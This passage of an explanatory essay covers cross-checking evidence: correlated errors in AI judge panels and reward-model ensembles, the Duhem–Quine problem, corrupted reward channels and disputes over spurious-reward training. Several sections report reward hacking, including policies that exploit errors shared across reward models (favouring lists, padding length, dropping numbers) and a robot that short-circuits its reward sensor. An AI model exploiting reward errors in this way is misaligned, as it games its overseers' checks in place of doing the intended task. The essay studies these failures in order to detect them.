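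Multiplying the chances together is valid only if the methods err independently. If all four share a false assumption that pushes their results towards the same wrong value, they will agree anyway.

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt gave a general account of this reasoning in 1981. He called a result robust if it can be detected, measured or derived in several independent ways. He also recommended finding out where the agreement breaks down and explaining why. Wimsatt warned that methods can look independent when they share a flaw. His example was mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour traits because they benefit a group. Many models implied that group selection would rarely matter, but the biologist Michael Wade found that they shared simplifying assumptions that favoured this conclusion.

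The first five methods in Perrin's table also share the assumption that a visible grain behaves like a very large molecule. If this were false, all five results could be wrong together, so they are weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be. The last two methods don't need this assumption. Physicists can get Avogadro's number by dividing the charge that releases a standard amount of an element in electrolysis by the charge on a single ion. They can also use radioactivity to count the atoms in a given mass of helium one by one. The case for molecules therefore rests mainly on the agreement between these two methods and the five that use grains.

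Even Perrin's close agreements were partly luck. His most careful measurements of how far grains wander first gave 69, very near the 68 he had obtained from their heights. But his collaborator René Costantin then discovered that grains move more slowly near a wall, and Perrin's had started only 6 microns from the bottom of the container. Measurements made away from the walls gave 64.

All but one of the figures in the table are also above the modern value. Independent errors would normally fall on both sides of it, so either the methods shared a bias or physicists were more willing to trust results that resembled earlier ones. The agreement was still excellent evidence that molecules exist, because such different methods would be very unlikely to come within about 25 percent of each other if there were no molecules to count. It was much weaker evidence that the number was 64 rather than 60.

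### How many independent instruments is a panel worth?

There is a simple formula for how much shared error reduces the value of extra instruments. Suppose that the errors of *n* instruments each have variance σ², and that the average correlation between pairs of them is *r*. The error of their average then has variance

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the errors are independent, *r* is zero and this is just σ²/*n*. To find how many independent instruments would do equally well, set the expression equal to σ²/*m* and solve for *m*:

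effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This is why eight answer-checker verdicts with a correlation of 0.53 were equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. As *n* increases, the effective number approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. If *r* is 0.5, three instruments are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten to 1.8, and a million to just under 2.

Even this formula can overstate how independent the instruments are, because a correlation reflects only errors that rise and fall together from case to case. If every thermometer in a network read 2 degrees high, plus some independent random error, the correlation between their errors would be zero. The formula would count each thermometer as fully independent, but their average would still be about 2 degrees too high.

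### Nine judges and 51 shared mistakes

Developers who distrust a single AI judge often use a panel and take a majority vote. They commonly choose models from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

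For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every mistake and a 0 for every right answer, and then calculated the correlation for all 36 pairs of judges. The average was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With this average correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Panels of five were already worth 1.96 on average, so the last four judges added very little.

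All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On 29 of the 51, the judges all gave the same wrong answer, and on the other 22 they split between the two wrong answers. They were unanimous on 319 pairs in total, so their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. A developer who assumed independent errors would have expected about 0.02 percent.

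The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. In Kohli's simulation of judges with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the real panel's accuracy only to 72.2 percent.

Some of these shared mistakes may actually be errors in the human labels. If most of the hundred people misread a pair and all nine judges read it correctly, Kohli's method counts nine mistakes, which raises the correlation. Many of the pairs were also ambiguous, so the most common answer was not always clearly right. But label errors and ambiguity probably don't explain all of the correlation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

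Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. A developer therefore has to measure how independent her judges are, because which companies made them is a poor guide.

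### A panel that beat its best member

A panel can still be useful when its effective number is about two. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "colour: silver". They ran one model from each of seven families with three different prompts, making 21 configurations. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

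The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. This gap is bigger than the one Kohli found, but the two comparisons are not quite the same, because each family in SynthAVE contributed only one model. The 0.53 therefore measures how much a model repeats its own mistakes across rewordings of the prompt. Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 89.9 percent for one model with three prompts.

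The full panel was right on 95.0 percent of the products, and the best single configuration was right on 92.1 percent. The panel's figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers accepted the existing label as correct when the panel agreed with it, as it did for 89 percent of the products. Even so, the result usefully qualifies Kohli's. The effective number describes how much averaging reduces the variation in error, but whether a panel outperforms its best member also depends on how good that member is and what kinds of mistakes the others make.

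### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also use a panel during training by averaging the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble. This tests the panel harder than judging a fixed set of answers does, because training favours outputs that score highly by mistake.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied how well ensembles withstand this. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text the model saw. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each version. The 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on new human preferences similar to their training data. But after a policy had trained on one reward model's scores, the reward models' scores for its outputs differed more, especially between models from different pretraining runs.

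Ensembles of five reward models did better than single ones. In one test, the researchers generated many summaries of an online post, chose the one with the highest score, and used a larger reward model to compare it with an ordinary output of the same policy. The chosen summary won 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model picked it, 87.3 percent when the picking was done by an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90 percent when the ensemble's members came from five different pretraining runs.

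However, policies still learned to exploit errors that all the ensemble members shared. A policy trained to be a helpful assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8 percent of the answers in the human preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details is less likely to contradict the source text. Some ensembles lower an output's score when their members' ratings differ, but this helps little when all the members overrate the output.

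Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can push a policy far from the reward models' training examples, into a region where the models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their evaluation had a similar weakness, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and missed some of the damage. A separate language model that was not trained on that data found more cases where stronger optimisation had made the outputs worse.

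Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, later proved a theorem that fits these results. If a developer trains a policy on the average of *n* reward models from the same training process, then as *n* grows, the policy's performance approaches what it would have been with the average of all the reward models the process could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. A large ensemble therefore solves the problem if the process is right on average, but it doesn't remove a bias in the process, such as favouring lists. Averaging many readings from a thermometer in the sun likewise gives a precise temperature that is too high.

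### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that looking for bad rewards by checking where the members of an ensemble disagree cannot detect an error that every member makes. Suppose that five judges give a letter scores of 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The letter may deserve an 8, with the judges' individual errors cancelling out, or it may deserve a 5, with all five judges overrating flattering letters by 3 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish between them.

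An error that added 3 points to every letter's score would do no harm, because the training algorithm subtracts the average. But if only flattering letters got the extra points, training would favour flattery.

In the simplest version of their theory, each judge's error is the sum of a shared part *c* and an individual part *u*, which vary independently. With *n* judges,

variance of the average error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*n*,

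expected disagreement = ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × Var(*u*).

The shared part does not appear in the second equation. Suppose one panel of five judges has a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.1, while another has no shared error and an individual variance of 2. The first panel's disagreement is 0.08, but the variance of its average error is 1.02. The second panel's disagreement is 1.6, twenty times as much, but the variance of its average error is 0.4. A developer who chose the panel whose judges agreed more would get the less accurate reward.

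Averaging still helps with individual errors, though perhaps less than one would hope. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, then used the judges' scores to select one answer per problem. Selecting by the average score of five judges gave a right answer for 10.0 percent of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for a single judge. But 36.7 percent of the problems had a right answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average at selecting right answers.

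To detect a shared error, a developer needs either information from outside the panel or an additional assumption about how the judges err. But if she compares all the judges with a single stronger judge, any mistake by the stronger judge looks like an error the whole panel shares, just as a wrong human label would in Kohli's experiment. Afrin and Shihab show that comparing the panel with two outside sources removes this distortion if the two sources' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. They think this condition is most plausible when the sources work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

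### Which checks are really different?

Running a program's tests is a cross-check on a judge that reads the code, because each can catch errors that the other misses. A confident comment in the code may lead the judge to overrate the program, but it doesn't affect whether the program passes its tests. The judge may notice that a sorting program merely stores the answers to its three test cases, which the tests can't detect. Using both is therefore probably better than using two judges or two similar test suites.

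This advantage can disappear if both checks have the same origin. Suppose a developer asks a language model for a program that sorts names alphabetically and has the same model write the tests. If the model mistakenly treats all capital letters as coming before lower-case ones, the program will put "Zoe" before "adam" and still pass the tests. Running the program is still an objective procedure, but the expected answer came from the same mistake as the program.

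A proof checker such as Lean is about as independent of human taste as a check can be, because a proof's elegance or confident tone doesn't affect the result. But if someone mistranslates the theorem, every checker that uses the translation will check the wrong theorem. A second proof checker could catch this error only if somebody translated the theorem again from the original.

Expert review can also provide a cross-check if the experts see some cases on which the automatic judges agree. Many pipelines send an output to a person only when the judges disagree, so they never uncover an error that all the judges make. Scarinci and colleagues had an expert settle the 1,416 cases in which the panel contradicted the existing label, and also check a sample of 400 in which the panel and the label agreed. The expert overturned 12 of the 400 (3.0 percent), and a second expert who could not see the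 first one's answers overturned 5. Neither overturned any of the 100 unanimous verdicts in the sample. That result is much more reassuring than Kohli's 9.1 percent, although the sample is small and these verdicts also matched a label that a different procedure had produced.

Developers can also check a grader against later outcomes, such as whether a program crashes in use, a forecast comes true, or a patient gets better. These outcomes don't depend on the grader's judgment of the output. But they often arrive too late to score millions of training examples, and they depend on luck and circumstances as well as on the quality of the output. A patient can recover after bad advice, so a developer may need many cases before she can use outcomes to evaluate the grader.

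When the task is to write a tactful letter, the available checks may all depend on human judgment. A reward model learns from human raters' choices, and a judge model learns from text that people wrote and often from human preferences too. People may also write the rubric that the judge applies. If people tend to mistake warmth for tact, all of these checks may share the mistake, so they could agree and still be wrong. Reward models that start from the same base model can also share errors that don't come from the raters.

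Such a developer could still ask the people who received the letters how they felt, or see whether they replied and how the relationship went afterwards. These are better cross-checks than another reward model, although a flattering letter might do well on them for the wrong reasons. Judgements of what is fair or right are harder to check this way, and even agreement among moral traditions is weaker evidence if the traditions influenced one another.

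Formal guarantees for learners that can observe the same reward from several states also assume a limit on how many of the observations are corrupt. Checks from different sources may conflict. When Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families, the correlation between their rankings was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests, where the judges tended to prefer opposite answers and no exact verifier was available to determine which of them was wrong.

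## Decide which assumption is at fault when results conflict

When two judges rank the same answers in opposite orders, they can't both be right, but the rankings alone don't show which one is wrong. Similarly, when a measurement contradicts a scientist's theory, the fault could lie in the theory, the instrument or another assumption. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about how to decide which assumption is at fault, and AI researchers have proved theorems about cases where the doubtful evidence is a reward or a person's behaviour.

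### Duhem's argument and Quine's extension of it

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis *H* seldom predicts an observation *O* by itself. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, which are background claims, often about the instrument. A failed test therefore has this form:

if *H* and *A*₁ and … and *A*ₙ, then *O*;

not *O*;

so at least one of *H*, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ is false.

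When results conflict, logic alone shows only that at least one assumption is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Duhem's remark that the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed".

Duhem's example was the dispute over whether light consists of particles, as Newton's followers thought, or waves. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault's experiment showed that light travels more slowly in water, and some physicists thought this had refuted the particle theory for good. Duhem replied that it showed only that there was an error somewhere in the set of propositions from which Newton's followers derived the speed, which included assumptions about how water acts on the particles. He was sure that physicists could have built a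 particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared enough to try.

Duhem made this claim only about physics, but in 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge. In his view, a person's beliefs form a web that meets experience only at its edges, so she can keep any belief, whatever she observes, if she changes enough of the others. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none can give up that belief, or she can decide that she is on a different street or hallucinating. Quine thought that even the laws of logic were open to revision.

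The name "Duhem–Quine thesis" covers two claims that need different support. Duhem's follows from elementary logic if predictions need auxiliary assumptions. Quine's also requires that some set of changes could always rescue the hypothesis, which is much harder to establish. Neither claim implies that every rescue is equally sensible. Quine thought that people prefer the revision that disturbs their other beliefs least, though he regarded this as a fact about human psychology and convenience.

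### Neptune, Vulcan and a loose connector

In the first half of the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not follow the orbit Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier separately calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to explain the discrepancy, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had predicted.

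Mercury's orbit also departed slightly from the prediction, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, this time between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers called it Vulcan and spent decades looking for it, but it does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory of gravity.

Duhem hoped that scientists' "good sense" would guide them in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that good sense offers little help, since positing an unseen planet was sensible both times but succeeded with Neptune and failed with Vulcan. That is fair for the moment when each discrepancy appeared. But astronomers could also look for the planets, and as the searches for Vulcan failed, blaming an unseen planet became less reasonable.

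Physicists faced a much faster version of the problem in September 2011. The OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, had travelled the roughly 730 kilometres from CERN in Switzerland to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy in about 60 nanoseconds less than light would have taken. According to relativity, this should be impossible. But the result also depended on the measured distance, the neutrinos' departure time, and a chain of cables and clocks that compared the time at the two sites.

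An observation from 1987 already counted against OPERA's result. Neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached the Earth a few hours before its light. Physicists could explain that lead by the time light takes to escape such an explosion. If those neutrinos had been faster than light by the same proportion as OPERA's, they would have arrived about four years early. Duhem's argument allows a defender to rescue the result by replying that OPERA's neutrinos had far more energy and that the effect might depend on energy.

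The team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, which removed most of the doubt about when the neutrinos had set out. The neutrinos still seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. But the new run used the same timing chain, and when the team tested it piece by piece, they found a fibre-optic connector that was not fully screwed in. It delayed the time signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the detector's clock ran behind and recorded arrivals too early. A second fault, in the clock itself, had partly offset the first.

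To check that the connector was to blame, physicists looked at cosmic-ray particles that had crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. The difference between the two detectors' clocks had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in 2008 and stayed at the new value until the repair. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory with its own timing system, measured neutrinos from the same beam travelling at the speed of light to within its margin of error, as did OPERA after its data were corrected.

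### What one can keep and what one should keep

After all this, a determined believer could still have held that OPERA's neutrinos moved faster than light, but only by supposing that ICARUS had a timing error of just the right size and that the shift in 2008 had some other cause. The philosopher Larry Laudan replies to Quine's admirers that being logically able to keep a hypothesis does not make it reasonable to do so. He accuses those who draw radical conclusions about science of moving from the nearly trivial claim that a hypothesis can logically be kept to the claim that keeping it is reasonable, which they have not established.

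When a prediction fails, logic alone implicates the theory and the instrument equally, but one can still be much more likely to be at fault. Suppose that a physicist is 99 percent sure of her theory and 90 percent sure that her instrument works, and that the two are independent. The prediction cannot fail if both are right. Suppose it is equally likely to fail in each of the other cases, which together have a probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.109. If it fails, the probability that the instrument is faulty becomes 0.10 / 0.109, or about 92 percent, while the probability that the theory is false rises only to 0.01 / 0.109, or about 9 percent.

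Now suppose she had calibrated the instrument so well before the experiment that she was 99.9 percent sure it was accurate. The same failed prediction would then make the theory about 91 percent likely to be false. Calibration therefore improves the reading and also helps determine whether the theory or the instrument is more likely at fault when a prediction fails.

The starting probabilities still come from somebody's judgement. Some sociologists of science argue that career interests and political loyalties determine which assumption scientists blame when logic doesn't settle the question. They may be right about particular disputes, especially early ones, but there is usually less room for these influences if scientists can test the assumptions separately.

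It can be more accurate to think of auxiliary assumptions as instruments than as premises. An instrument normally has a record, because people have used it for other purposes and would probably have noticed if it failed, whereas a premise might have no support apart from the argument in which it appears. Satellite timing had a long record, so physicists could check each link in OPERA's timing chain without taking a view on relativity. The comparison works less well for an assumption that nobody can test outside the dispute. For example, a developer who assumes that raters' approval tracks tact has no record of that assumption holding up in other uses.

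### A robot that cannot trust its rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analyse what a learner can do when its rewards may be wrong. One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. In their model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states, and each state *s* has an intended reward between 0 and 1. The learner sees

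observed reward(*s*) = *C*ₛ(intended reward(*s*)),

where *C*ₛ, the corruption function, can differ from state to state. In a normal room it leaves the reward unchanged, and in the shower it returns 1 whatever the intended reward is. The learner's regret is the difference between the intended reward it collects and the most that any policy could have collected in that world.

Suppose the robot has 100 time steps to divide between the shower, where the observed reward is 1, and the kitchen, where it is 0. If both readings are right, the robot should spend all its time in the shower. But in another possible world, the intended reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen, and corruption reverses both readings. The robot sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends *k* steps in the shower, its regret is 100 − *k* in the first world and *k* in the second.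 Its worst-case regret is at least 50, and is exactly 50 only if it divides its time equally.

The general proof uses the same trick. For any world, replace every intended reward *r* with 1 − *r* and let the corruption function undo the change, so that the observed rewards stay the same. Take the world in which the gap between the best possible total, *M*, and the worst, *m*, is as large as it can be. A policy that collects *G* there over *t* steps collects *t* − *G* in the mirror image, where the best possible total is *t* − *m*. Its regrets are

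*M* − *G* in the first world and *G* − *m* in the mirror image.

These add up to *M* − *m*, the largest regret that any policy can suffer anywhere, so at least one of them must be at least half that amount. Without assumptions about how rewards go wrong, no policy can guarantee less than half of the worst possible regret. A learner that ignores its rewards and moves at random does about as well by this standard as the most sophisticated learner.

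Everitt and colleagues say the result is unsurprising, because if the reward can be corrupted in any way whatsoever, the observed reward has no connection with the intended one. Like Duhem's argument, the theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions, but not that the assumptions developers actually make are unreasonable. Most developers have good reason to doubt that their verifier reverses every verdict.

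### Rewards observed from somewhere else

A learner can lose almost everything even if developers make sure that the readings are right in certain trusted states, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory, and assume that at most *q* of the other states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct cases where this happens even under additional assumptions that make the task easier. With ten untrusted states, two of which may be corrupt, the loss can be 0.9 per step out of a possible 1, even for a learner that knows about the corruption and tries to allow for it.

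The learner can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the shower's reading is falsely high, no other reading ever contradicts it. Learning becomes possible if the learner can also find out about a state's reward without being in it. For example, a supervisor might carefully evaluate a recorded situation, or the learner might read stories about situations it has never been in.

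In a two-state version, the robot receives readings for both rooms wherever it is, and it knows that at most one room corrupts the readings received there. Suppose that in both rooms it reads 1 for the shower and 0 for the kitchen. If the intended rewards were anything else, both rooms would have to be corrupt, so the readings must be right. An ordinary learner would receive a reading only for the room it was in, 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, so it could rule out only that both readings were wrong.

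If the two rooms gave conflicting readings for the shower, the robot could tell that one of them was corrupt but not which. A third reading, from the hallway, would identify the corrupt one, since at most one of the three could be wrong. In general, the learner can work out every intended reward if it can observe each state either from a trusted state or from more than 2*q* states. In the second case, the majority of the readings must be right.

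A trusted state serves the same purpose as the reference cases in calibration. Observing a reward from several states cross-checks it, and the limit on corrupt states sets how many of those checks can be wrong at once. The guarantee holds only if that limit is met. A panel of nine judges meets it if no more than four are ever wrong about the same case, but in Kohli's experiment all nine were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences.

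A faulty sensor also differs from a biased rater. The shower affects only the readings that the robot takes there, so moving to another room helps. Raters who mistake warmth for tact will overrate a warm letter wherever and whenever they read it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions from theirs.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

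An AI system could instead try to infer what people want from what they do. This would be fairly easy if people always chose what was best by their own standards, but they make mistakes, many of them systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much the inferred preferences depend on what an observer assumes about those mistakes.

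They describe a person by a reward function, which represents her preferences, and a planner, which turns preferences into behaviour and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose that a woman always orders salad and never cake. Each of these accounts fits perfectly:

| How she chooses | What she prefers |
|---|---|
| She orders what she most wants | Salad |
| She orders what she least wants | Cake |
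| She orders salad regardless of what she wants | Anything, or nothing |

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help. Asking her doesn't solve the problem either, because her answers are also behaviour, and someone who systematically chooses what she doesn't want might also misreport what she wants.

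In Duhem's terms, the reward function is the hypothesis and the planner is the auxiliary assumption. Most people would reject the second and third accounts as silly, and a scientist might hope to do so with Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that fits has to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The silly accounts are only slightly more complex than the behaviour, because they consist of a description of it and one short instruction.

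A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of human preferences would have to include a great many details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account is longer but do not prove it, partly because nobody has precisely defined a sensible account.

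"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. A sensible account of someone's behaviour combines their preferences with a planner that acts on them. If every preference is reversed, and the planner is replaced with one that pursues the opposite of whatever preferences it receives, the behaviour stays the same. In any reasonable programming language, the two reversals take only a few extra symbols.

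### Why simplicity works better in physics

Physicists also have theories that fit the same data equally well. If they relabelled all positive electric charges as negative and vice versa, every prediction would stay the same. The choice of labels doesn't matter in practice, because an engineer who uses either one consistently will build the same radio. Reversing a person's preferences likewise leaves every prediction of her behaviour unchanged, but an AI system that uses the inferred preferences to decide what to do for her will act in opposite ways under the two accounts.

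When physicists use simplicity to choose between theories that differ in substance, they can usually check the choice later. A simple curve and a complicated one may both fit all of today's measurements but predict different results tomorrow, so a new measurement can show that the simple curve was the wrong choice. In the preference problem, all the accounts predict the same thing for every possible observation of behaviour, so no later observation can show that the observer chose badly.

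People nevertheless infer one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Some of these seem very safe. If an observer assumes that a chess player is trying to win, she can learn a lot about the player's planner from the blunders, much as a technician learns about a thermometer from water at a known temperature. She could then apply this knowledge of the player's impatience or overconfidence to choices where the goal is less obvious. But she can't check whether the calibration holds for those choices, and the calibration itself relied on an assumption about the player's goal.

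The theorem also leaves out evidence about how the brain produces behaviour. Neuroscience could plausibly rule out a planner that is just a huge list of what to do in each situation. It's less clear that neuroscience could rule out the reversed account, since a brain process that seeks high values of one quantity also seeks low values of its negative. An observer would still have to decide which to call a preference. The argument therefore weakens the case for relying on observation alone, but it doesn't give much reason to doubt that people prefer comfort to pain.

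### Random rewards that improved a model's mathematics

Language model training has its own unresolved case of a failed prediction. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with rewards assigned by the equivalent of a coin toss. A random reward has a J of zero, so training should have had no systematic effect. Instead, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

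The prediction of no improvement depended on several assumptions, and each rival explanation blames a different one.

| Assumption behind the prediction | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The training algorithm has no systematic effect of its own | Clipping strengthens the model's existing habits |
| A higher benchmark score means better mathematics | The model saw the problems in pretraining and now recalls the answers |
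| Random rewards affect strong and weak models alike | Strong models lose less from wrong rewards |
| The results are typical | Some runs improve by luck |

Clipping limits how much each update can change the probability of each token, or piece of text. With a typical limit of 20 percent, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Shao and colleagues argued that this biases training with random rewards towards what the model already tends to do. Their model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, though it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65 percent of its answers before training with random rewards and in as many as 95.6 percent afterwards. Answers with code were right about 61 percent of the time, considerably more often than answers without it.

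They tested this habit by making the model begin every answer with a sentence stating that it would use Python. Accuracy rose by 15 points without any training, while most models from other families did worse with the same prompt. This is good evidence that much of the gain came from using an existing skill more often. It is less clear whether clipping increased the habit. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, but results varied a lot between runs and some runs still improved.

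In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated this test on the same model and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They found that clipping affected no more than 0.2 percent of tokens, and calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

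That calculation is less decisive than it seems, because with random rewards the unclipped part pushes in each direction equally often and largely cancels out over time. If clipping always pushed in the same direction, a push 17 times smaller would catch up with the accumulated noise after about 17², or roughly 300, updates. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence that clipping is not needed. But the two teams used different software and prompts, and Shao and colleagues report that prompting this model with even meaningless placeholder text can raise its initial score. Each team can therefore question whether the other ran a fair test, as in Weber's dispute with his rivals.

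There is also strong evidence that test problems leaked into this model's pretraining data (contamination). Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of using general reasoning.

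Shao and colleagues found that inaccurate rewards changed the model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on a 2025 mathematics competition, whose problems were too new for the model to have seen. One would expect such small changes if the model had been recalling answers, but the competition was also much harder than MATH-500, so a small gain would also fit the model-strength explanation. They also found that the model kept its accuracy on familiar problems with changed numbers, which simple recall would not explain.

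Chen and colleagues favour model strength as the explanation, reasoning that a strong model produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. They report that random rewards improved a strong version of Llama, from 65.6 to 76.6 percent in one run, while a smaller Qwen-Math model failed to make similar gains. But they also note that the Llama model's base and teacher models both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so its improvement could be due to either strength or contamination.

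Their mathematical account also has a gap. It can help explain why training disturbs strong models less, but not why they improve. Suppose 14 of a group of 16 answers are right. By their measure, a perfect verifier would give the right answers a combined advantage of 14 × 2 / 16 = 1.75, and random rewards destroy all of it on average. The same is true for a weak model, since the average loss always equals the whole signal.

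Experiments on problems that no model could have memorised have made more progress. Wu and colleagues found no sign of contamination in a set of reasoning problems that use newly defined mathematical operations. Random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on these problems from 27.2 to 53.6 percent, while correct rewards raised it to 82.4 percent. Random rewards also raised a Llama model's score from 60.4 to 69.2 percent. These results fit the researchers' view that poor rewards help mainly where a model is already capable. A high starting score is not enough, however, since the Qwen model's accuracy on another reasoning benchmark fell from 45.2 to 32.7 percent.

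Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated their own arithmetic problems and used random rewards to train saved copies of one model, OLMo-2-7B, from different points in its development. One copy, saved just after training began on higher-quality, more specialised data, started at 13.5 percent and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. So contamination can't be the whole explanation, although the specialised data may well have prepared the model for problems of this type.

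They also compared that copy with one saved just before the specialised data was introduced. Both copies trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later copy, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 respectively. The number of wrong answers that happened to receive a reward was the same for both copies, so Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for the difference between them, which must depend on something about the learner itself.

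In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When they removed the instruction too, no run ever scored above 23 percent. The model can't have learned any mathematics from meaningless text, so the successful runs must have made it better at using what it already knew. Mao and colleagues allow that the improvement could be as shallow as a more reliable way of producing answers.

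Luck could still explain the result. Across twelve copies of OLMo-2 from the later stage of its development, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three copies. In the copy with the largest average gain, four of the eight runs accounted for most of it. A habit whose frequency drifts at random will become dominant in some runs and disappear in others, and a researcher who happens to see the runs where it dominates will report an improvement.

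Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as open. It may not have a single answer, since the idea that one cause explains every case is itself an auxiliary assumption. Recalled answers could explain much of the Qwen result on MATH-500 but none of the OLMo result on new arithmetic problems. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still favour clipping as the explanation, and add that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

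Developers can guard against the mistake without settling the cause. A chemist who measures a pollutant also runs the test on pure water, and attributes to the pollutant only what exceeds that result. A developer can train a second copy of her model with random rewards and subtract its gain in the same way. In the original experiment, correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points and random rewards 21.4, a difference of only 7.7, so most of the gain from correct rewards was not evidence that the model had learned from being told which answers were right. The subtraction is rough, because correct rewards might have produced some of the same 21.4 points in a different way. The results also vary enough that she would need several runs of each kind.

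## Check whether the researcher or the learner is steering the reading

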